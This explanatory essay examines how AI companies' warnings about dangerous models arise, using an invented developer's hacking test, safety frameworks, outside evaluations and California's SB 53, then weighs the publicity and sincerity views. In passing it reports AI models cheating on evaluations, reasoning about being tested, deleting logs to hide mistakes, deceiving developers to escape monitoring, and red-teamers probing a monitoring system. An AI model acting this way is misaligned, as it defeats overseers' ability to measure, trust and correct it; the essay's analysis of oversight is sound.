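# Company warnings about dangerous AI models: publicity, reporting and independent checks

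## How a claim that a model is dangerous reaches the public

A danger claim is a public statement that an AI model can do, has done or may soon do serious harm. Many such claims come from the companies that build the models. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models for abilities like computer hacking or help with biological weapons, publish some of the results, and sell access to the same models. Some people regard the warnings as advertising and some as honest alarm, while others suspect that the companies keep their worst findings to themselves. It is easier to judge between these views if one knows how a claim comes about and how much of the original finding remains in newspaper reports.

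Most danger claims concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legally defines them as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is only a stand-in for ability, and from 2027 a state department must consider every year whether the definition still fits.

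### From a test to a headline

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, has just trained a new model. Larkfield's testers collect 40 programs, each with one publicly known security flaw, and run them on machines without their usual defences. They describe each flaw to the model and ask for an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to break in. The model succeeds on 22 programs. The testers then read the logs and see that in four of these cases the model had found a finished exploit that someone had left on the machine, so a strict count is 18. They also have two baselines, which are results on the same task from existing tools, earlier models or people. Larkfield's previous model succeeded on 15 programs, and a junior tester with free software succeeded on 12.

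By this point the testers have chosen the programs, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, and these choices can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. It measured length by how long a task would take a human. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

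Larkfield's managers now compare the result with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which test results call for which precautions. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a Preparedness Framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, internal teams usually start by checking whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Larkfield's threshold is "substantial help to a moderately skilled attacker". The committee splits over whether 18 or 22 programs out of 40 amounts to that. The chief executive decides to treat the threshold as crossed and limit the first release, and the split vote stays in the minutes.

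Real frameworks leave at least as much room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. A company's announcement that a model has crossed its threshold therefore reflects the company's judgement as well as a measurement.

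Larkfield also hires a third-party evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. The evaluator has five days and may question the model but not examine its internal workings. It tests the model on 15 programs that the evaluator chose, this time with normal defences running, and the model breaks into two of them. These conditions are close to common practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often work with limited access and information, and for days rather than weeks. The UK government's AI institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

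The developer may also have a say in what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with several companies, omits some supporting detail without marking the omissions.

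The first public document is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. Cards can be very long. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a 122-page card for two Anthropic models, with 36 pages on the most serious risks. A card can also serve as the report that SB 53 requires at release. Larger developers must use that report to summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may black out text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

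Some of this secrecy is reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, but holds that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. Nobody would want Larkfield's exploits published, but a specialist would need to see them to judge their quality. The card gives the score of 22 out of 40, mentions the four doubtful cases in a footnote, notes the missing defences and includes the previous model's 15. The safety team leaves out the junior tester's 12 because the comparison was rough. It gives the outside evaluator's work one sentence and omits the figure of two in 15. The team then adds its interpretation, that the model "meaningfully advances offensive cyber capability". In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) argues that the decisive change happens at this step,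 when a developer turns a score into a statement about capability or risk.

Communications staff write the blog post. They reduce four pages of the card to one line: "The model wrote working attacks against more than half of the programs we tested." The actual figure was 22 of 40. The post omits the footnote, the fact that defences were missing, and the earlier model's score. Simplifying is hard even for people with nothing to sell. In a 2025 note on its own publications, METR described trying to prevent predictable misreadings of surprising results without slanting the results towards its own worldview.

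California law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. As written, the rule covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. Larkfield's sentence would probably still be allowed, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and a score on 40 test programs falls far short of a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

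The day before release, Larkfield sends the post and the card to a few reporters under embargo, an agreement that gives them material early if they publish only at a set time, normally chosen by the source. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, embargoes usually leave reporters free to seek outside comment, and a reporter who breaks one can lose access to later material from the same source. The extra hours are meant for checking, but they help less with an unreleased model because the independent expert a reporter calls has probably never used it. On the briefing call, Larkfield's head of safety adds an untested claim that the next model will be "considerably stronger".

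Companies do not always control when their warnings become public. In March 2026, Fortune found a draft blog post in an unsecured Anthropic data store and reported, before the planned announcement, the company's belief that its unreleased Claude Mythos posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks (Fortune, 2026).

An editor then has perhaps ten words for the headline, and newsrooms differ in how they use them. Larkfield's story runs as "New AI can hack more than half of software, maker warns". The headline generalizes from 40 programs to all software, and it omits that the flaws were already known and that the testers had described them to the model. A senator quotes it that afternoon and calls for a hearing. People are now discussing a figure of "more than half", although the strict count was 45% and a junior tester with free tools had reached 30%.

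Every omission in this example makes the finding more alarming, but the process can also make a model look safer than it is. If Larkfield's testers had stopped after two days, or had tested a version trained to refuse such requests, the score might have understated what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outsiders fuller access would reduce both missed dangers and overestimates.

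### Four kinds of danger claim

Larkfield's headline was about what a model can do. Companies also warn about what a model did in a staged test, what it did in the real world, and what its successors may do. News coverage often fails to distinguish these claims, although evidence for one may be nearly useless for another.

A capability claim is a claim that a model can do a particular thing, such as write a working exploit for a known flaw. One verified success proves that the model can do it. How much that matters depends on how often the model succeeds, under what conditions, and how much it adds to what people could already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a way to test how much a model adds, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps towards a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare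 their success rates. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because the result might have been different with a better prompt or more time.

Claims about behaviour under test describe what a model did in a constructed scenario, for example that it deleted a log in a simulated office to hide its mistake. To judge such a claim, a reader needs the exact set-up, the number of runs, and some indication of whether the model had recognised the test. METR believes the wording of instructions can itself affect how often a model cheats, and it saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour because OpenAI had detected and reported it. It wrote that a much better-behaved successor might worry it more, since that model could have learned to evade detection. Under California's SB 53, a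 model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as a "critical safety incident", but not if the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

An incident claim is a claim that something happened, such as "the model broke into another company's servers". An investigator wants to see logs, the model's instructions, the safeguards in force and the victim's own account. Success rates and baselines matter much less. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. After a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the AI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

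A forecast is a claim about models that do not exist yet, such as "within two years, systems like this will break into well-defended networks unaided". No experiment on today's model can confirm that. The evidence consists of trends, the reasoning that extends them, and the forecaster's record. Nobody can keep that record unless forecasts include a date and a probability, and some forecasts are nearly impossible to score even then. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at over 10%. If humanity survived the decade, that would hardly count against the estimate, because survival was the more likely outcome under it.

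### Who makes the claims, and what they can see

Company executives can see more than anyone outside the company, if they ask. The large laboratories use unreleased models weeks before the public does and have early training data on later models months ahead. Axios points out that their warnings therefore often concern progress that outsiders can't see. But much of what an executive knows about a particular test will have come from a summary like the one Larkfield's committee received, and the executive is also responsible for sales and fundraising.

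Safety staff run the tests and read the logs, so they are the best-placed witnesses to what a model can do and how it behaves under test. That advantage shrinks when they make forecasts. A researcher who has watched a model cheat knows something that outsiders do not, but predicting the fate of humanity from that relies on arguments that outsiders can examine too.

Former staff no longer depend on their employer's goodwill, but their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. The attention a warning receives bears little relation to the speaker's seniority. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", his warning drew 142 million views on the social network X, by Axios's count. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been saying similar things for years. Staff who want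 to disclose evidence, and not just an opinion, have narrower protection. SB 53's new safeguards apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They cover disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to reporters. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

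Third-party evaluators' access varies between engagements. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In the autumn, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, and it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

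Most legislators learn of a danger claim from the same posts and articles as their voters, but a few public bodies get more information. Under California's system, companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the government's role as verifying the companies' claims. The system has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual digest due from January 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated. A California official could therefore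 have good reason to think a company's public warning is exaggerated, or too mild, and be unable to show the public why.

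## The view that danger claims serve as publicity

Few people can see the evidence a regulator sees, and many judge a warning by asking who profits from it. That question became news in September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, backed him with the estimate of more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many observers took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggested that the companies could gain money from the coming listings and advance political goals ahead of the US midterm elections.

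Socialists, a Fox News columnist and an adviser to President Trump are among those who regard the warnings as publicity, though they have little else in common. They suggest four ways a warning could help the company that issues it: claims of danger imply that the model is powerful, talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, fear leads to rules that favour the company, and restricted access makes the product seem more valuable. Each explanation depends on different assumptions, so disproving one would not disprove the others.

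### Criti-hype

Writers who hold this view often use the word criti-hype. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech introduced it in 2021 for technology criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises the argument that critics often hype the technologies they attack because doing so makes the dangers look larger. A seller announces that a product can do something remarkable, and a critic accepts this without checking and describes what it would do to society. The critic gains an important subject, and the seller gains an opponent who vouches for the product's power.

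*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) cites the example of US Senator Jeff Merkley, who objected to emotion recognition software because governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. His objection assumes that the software works. A law written to stop that use would do little for a job applicant rejected because the same software misread their face.

The meaning of "criti-hype" has since shifted. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) applies the word to the companies themselves, using it to mean hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of the technology. In Vinsel's sense, a company that warns about its own model is still the seller, and the criti-hype begins when a journalist or campaigner repeats the warning without checking it. Vinsel's sense is more useful because it names a mistake that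 anyone can correct by finding out whether the product does what the seller says. Criticism of emotion recognition was hype insofar as the software did not work, but once an outsider has confirmed that a model can write a working exploit, worrying about exploits is no longer criti-hype, even if the seller benefits from the attention.

### Danger as proof of power

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes the advertising argument most directly in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the companies have to sell a belief about the future. Investors will pay the highest prices only for the most powerful technology, he says, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it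 can surely handle some work emails." Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise holds that such stories generate press and impress investors.

Serazio's argument also relies on the unstated premise that listeners think a company is speaking against its own interest when it warns about its product. Without that belief, a warning would work no better than a boast that the product is powerful, which every company makes and buyers discount. Warnings would therefore stop working as publicity if everyone came to see them as advertising.

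One well-known story shows how a test result can impress the public in this way. In 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model persuading a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari later repeated a nearly identical version. The article suggests that making a product sound scarier than it is may be the best advertising there is, partly because companies publish system cards voluntarily. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, but SB 53 has since made such reports compulsory for large developers, so the existence of a card is now weaker evidence that a company wants publicity. The omissions from a card are still good evidence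 of how the company wants people to see the model.

If claims of danger work as publicity, companies should warn more loudly when they need money, and investors should respond by paying more. Serazio notes that prominent technologists issued a similar warning in March 2023, in an open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. That sequence fits the publicity view, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophy paper, offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success increased both investment in AI and concern about where it was heading. Anthropic also told the AP that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which makes the timing of a warning in the weeks before a listing seem less significant.

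The advertising argument explains warnings about capability, and forecasts of superhuman systems, much more easily than it explains reports that a model cheated or deceived its developer. A model that can break into a bank's network is dangerous but also impressive, while one that ignores its instructions and deletes a customer's files is dangerous in a way no one would pay extra for. Serazio's line about work emails works only if the reader thinks about the model's strength and forgets about its reliability. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face fall in between, since they show both skill and poor control.

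Serazio's own research complicates the view that danger claims serve as publicity. A study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies sell convenience when they pay for and control the message. Warnings might still be publicity aimed at investors and governments, though at least one investor dislikes them. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to data centres, and asked for a more positive image. Amodei replied that the industry had lost the public's trust by failing to deliver on its promises, and that no glitzy campaign would win it back.

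Some people who hold this view go further and say that the danger is imaginary. Richard Seymour, who wrote the essay in Jacobin, argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says researchers call a regular pattern in its output a "goal" because the word helps them predict what it will do, and then treat the goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Seymour is right that researchers need an argument for treating a description as a cause. But a chess program can capture its opponent's queen without having an inner life. The safety concern is whether a system acts consistently towards results nobody wanted, and testers can investigate that without deciding what a goal really is.

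### Distant catastrophe and present harm

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a security laboratory at Berkeley, thinks danger claims benefit companies mainly by changing the subject. In the AP report, Shoker says that existential risk has once again taken priority over dangers that exist today, and that armed forces already use AI systems "to kill people". According to the same report, this shift is more comfortable for companies because fewer people ask about surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centres.

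The argument also has a conservative version. Marcus (2026), in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, lists the problems Big Tech is avoiding as social media addiction, algorithmic bias and reform of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Writers list different problems depending on what they already cared about, but they all argue that public attention is limited and that a company has more to fear from a present harm that someone can sue over than from a future one, so it gains whenever the conversation moves to the future.

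Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, puts this argument in historical context in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953, executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They called for more research instead of disputing the findings directly, which created doubt and delayed regulation. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril writes that AI executives do something new by announcing that their products might destroy civilisation. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents.

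Kayser-Bril dates the change to 2023. A US government document on AI from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 do not list the collapse of society among the risks. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about extinction. By September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the letter's words and, moments later, praising voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2023.

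This is suggestive, but again ChatGPT was released between the earlier documents and the later speech. Officials in 2023 had seen a far more capable system than officials in 2021, and might have changed their minds without any company's influence. Kayser-Bril also considers it duplicitous that no executive who signed the March 2023 letter paused. But the letter asked for a general moratorium, which is different from one company stopping while its competitors continue.

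The contrast with tobacco is most useful for comparing how a single company treats different harms. Cigarette makers disputed a harm that their customers were already suffering. Kayser-Bril notes that Meta and YouTube recently did much the same in court, where their experts said the evidence that their systems are addictive was too weak. If talk of future dangers is a diversion, a company that warns loudly about extinction should also play down the documented harms of its current products. The theory has more difficulty explaining a company that is equally frank about both.

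The best evidence on whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention from current harms concerns ordinary people, and it mostly goes against the argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers Hoes and Gilardi showed participants stories about existential risk. The participants became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. But a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, while a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has only so much money. The experiment doesn't show whether such institutions get distracted, and Shoker and Kayser-Bril are most concerned about them.

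*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the argument into steps and questions each one. Even if talk of extinction increased hype and investment, that would not by itself take attention from current harms. The paper argues that OpenAI's restrictive agreements suggest the company was trying to limit discussion of all harms, not using existential risk as a diversion. It accepts that some distraction is possible when a warning is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist, and explicitly belittles present problems. Some forecasts fit that description, but a report that a current model broke into a company's servers last month does not, because the break-in is itself a present harm.

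### Fear and the shape of regulation

The best-known advocate of the regulatory argument is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published a talk that called advanced AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain.

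According to this argument, frightened voters and officials demand strict rules, which cost money to follow, in lawyers, testing and delay. A company with billions in revenue can absorb these costs and a start-up can't, so the start-up gives up and the large company faces less competition. Sacks has since added two points. In August 2026 he warned that voluntary testing standards would be a "Trojan horse", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He said they would start as self-regulation, become compulsory, and hurt open models, which anyone can download and run. He also told Amodei that a federal agency for AI would make models queue for approval and put the United States behind China.

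If this view is right, the rules a company supports should burden its rivals more than itself. Anthropic's record on start-ups does not fit this well. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports Amodei's reply that the company did not back California's SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest laboratories. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei told critics in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones.

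Developers of open models cannot withdraw a model after release or watch how people use it, so a safety test that assumes such control will be harder for them to pass, whatever their size. Amodei wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing "the specific risks that they bring". Someone sincerely concerned about safety could have written that, but so could someone trying to shut out competitors, and only the text of an actual rule would show which aim it served.

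Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, objects that regulation and competition often coexist. His example is San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants, all subject to health and labour rules, though he concedes that big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. The example shows that rules need not destroy a market, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about queues, because restaurants don't submit every new dish for approval before serving it.

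Sacks also has interests at stake. 404 Media remarks that many of the industry's critics would agree that the warnings are self-serving, but that the point would be more convincing from someone other than Sacks and Elon Musk, who gained influence over AI policy by working for the president. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the claim a convenient line for people who want AI development to go faster. Sacks's interests don't disprove the claim, but anyone who distrusts Amodei's warnings because of his Anthropic shares should be equally skeptical of a venture capitalist's reassurances.

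### Do the companies want regulation?

Sacks and Kayser-Bril both hold the publicity view, but Sacks thinks the companies stir up fear to get regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they do it to avoid regulation. They cannot both be right about the same company and the same rule.

The AP reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for regulation and for independent tests before release, but experts told the AP that the companies also appear to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols while the market remains unregulated. Jones suspects regulatory capture when the companies call for laws, and in the same essay accuses them of obstructing real safeguards.

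Observers in Brussels and Washington may have reached opposite conclusions because companies welcome some rules and fear others. A developer might gladly accept safety tests for frontier models but fight hard against liability for copyright infringement or discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any position a company takes can count as self-serving. Testing the theory requires predicting which rules a company will support before it takes a position.

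SB 53 is a partial test of both versions of this view. Kayser-Bril's version predicts that companies will praise voluntary codes and resist binding law, but Anthropic supported SB 53, which is binding, and opposed a federal plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Sacks's version predicts a law that burdens small competitors, but SB 53 mostly spares them. This is weak evidence against both, because SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and its fines are small, so a company of Anthropic's size gave up little by supporting it.

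By September 2026 Sacks was making a different argument, that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission if they really believed their warnings. Bolt (2026) reported this challenge with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying "this is becoming a panic". The challenge is fair, and OpenAI had already met a small part of it. It paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

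### Scarcity and prestige

A company that calls a model too dangerous for general release has a reason to choose who gets it. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Sceptics see this as a familiar sales technique. People tend to value what they can't have, and those given access have a reason to play up its value. People without access cannot check whether the model is as good as its reputation.

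Suppose Larkfield says its new model is dangerous and offers it to only 30 large companies. A bank that is not on the list has to explain to its board why a competitor is. Larkfield has spent nothing on advertising, and the danger claim makes the restriction look responsible. Without that claim, the restriction might have looked like the result of a shortage or a high price.

Governments, at least, do value access to powerful models. After the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the British government began to assess how losing the top American models would harm its economy and security, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises. But the US government imposed that restriction, not Anthropic, and Britain was worried about productivity and cyberattacks. The episode shows that powerful models are valuable to those who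 have them, but not that Anthropic gained prestige by holding one back.

Of the four mechanisms, this one has the least evidence, partly because limited access has other good explanations. A developer may want to give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool, or may lack the computers to serve everyone. The three explanations predict different things. If safety is the reason, access should widen when the flaws are fixed or better safeguards are ready. If a shortage of computing power is the reason, access should widen when new data centres open, whatever the state of the safeguards. If prestige is the reason, the restriction should last about as long as the model has no equal, and the developer's warnings should weaken when a competitor releases something similar.

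### Intending the publicity and benefiting from it

The claim that companies issue warnings in order to profit is much stronger than the claim that they profit from issuing them. Writers who hold this view often switch between the two claims, sometimes within one article.

Sacks's phrase "sophisticated strategy" makes a claim about intention. So does his suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, which Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Yet in April 2026 he allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological and not commercial. *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (MRC Free Speech America, 2026) quotes him as saying that "regardless", it was a form of regulatory capture because it helped big companies. This argument is much easier to defend because it concerns only effects.

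The more careful writers focus on the effects of the warnings. Serazio calls them part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and says the risks can also be real. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Kayser-Bril raises the possibility of a secret meeting in 2023, like the one cigarette makers held, but thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story and promoted it.

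None of these writers produces evidence of intention like the records that eventually exposed the tobacco companies. Such evidence could be a marketing plan, an email about timing, or minutes in which someone proposes a warning to raise the share price. Some known facts also fit badly with a plan. Coxon's accusation included his own employer, and the AP found that his aims may not match those of the companies, which treated his post as an opportunity after it appeared. Hubinger's estimate is no higher than that of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023. Axios quotes Hinton as putting the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

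So the arguments support the weaker claim, but that claim explains little on its own. Umbrella makers benefit from rain without causing it. The benefit can explain why companies warn as they do only if it somehow influences the people who write the warnings.

Danger claims could plausibly come to serve as publicity without anyone planning it. People who think AI could be enormously powerful are more likely to join an AI company, and investors are more likely to fund a founder who thinks so. Communications staff learn which sentences reporters pick up and write more of them. Larkfield's headline came about in much this way, without anyone lying.

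If this version of the publicity view is right, employees are sincere about the dangers, but the company presents them in a slanted way. Outsiders can check for this by comparing what a company writes for specialists with what it writes for everyone else, and seeing which qualifications are left out of the second, as the earlier model's score was at Larkfield.

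## The view that the warnings are sincere

Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes through the main versions of the publicity view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and calls all of them "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are as worried as the people inside them, that the leaders who issue the warnings were issuing them before they had companies, and that the plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb".

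Alexander thinks the warnings don't come from a wish for profit. If they did, people with nothing to gain should be calmer, the warnings should have begun when the speakers acquired something to sell, and warning people should be good for business. Alexander thinks all three predictions are false.

### Worried experts outside the companies

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from AI, and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics without company affiliations. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* states that they had all published at top AI venues, where company researchers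 also publish.

The question covers both extinction and permanent loss of human control over the future, so the answers don't show which of the two a researcher expects. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey also randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question, one of which asks only about the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Alexander does not say which version his "over half" comes from, so the apparent rise since 2023 may be partly due to wording.

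A more common complaint is that too few people reply. For the 2023 survey, which used almost the same questions, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who started finished. There is stronger evidence in the answers of respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and so are unlikely to have replied out of concern about extinction. Their median answer was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

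Some bias could remain, but only a very large bias could account for all the reported worry. Suppose half of the replies put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be a third. If they were three times as likely, it would still be a quarter.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about extremely bad outcomes and got the same median as in 2023. At the time, OpenAI was new and had no chatbot to sell, and Anthropic did not exist. The matching medians are some evidence against the possibility that researchers who had barely considered the question picked up their worry from the news, which was full of company warnings in 2023.

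The data only partly support "just as concerned". In 2023 researchers in industry and in universities both gave median estimates of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's view of ordinary researchers. But the insiders whose warnings make headlines expect the danger much sooner. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10% for the next decade alone, while the survey asked about a century or set no time limit. Experts on a panel summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

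The panel may have been too cautious. Its least optimistic quarter gave a 30% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and its most optimistic quarter gave 81%. In 2026, AI solved one of those problems by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The insiders' forecasts about the speed of progress have looked better than the panel's, though that doesn't make the insiders right about extinction.

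Publishing in machine learning also doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the core ideas in AI safety, which is as much a reason to doubt their confident reassurance as their alarm. AI Impacts itself treats its survey answers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. The answers are useful mainly because they show that worry is common among people with no AI company to promote.

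Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning and began warning the public in 2023. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Hinton therefore belongs with the former staff, and Bengio is the better example. LeCun is not worried, and Alexander points out that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks money only pushes people towards alarm.

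### Amodei before Anthropic

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a discussion about how to make advanced AI safe, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studies the problem. The other participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page edited transcript.

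According to Alexander, company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" in those days. The transcript does not support this for Amodei, who spent much of the conversation arguing that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had learned to maximise smiling faces instead of happiness and covered the universe with them. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, found this class of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. When they discussed learned vision systems, whose workings nobody fully understands, Amodei was "skeptical" that an AI using such methods "would necessarily be dangerous". He did agree at once that an error in a system that rewrites itself could distort its purpose.

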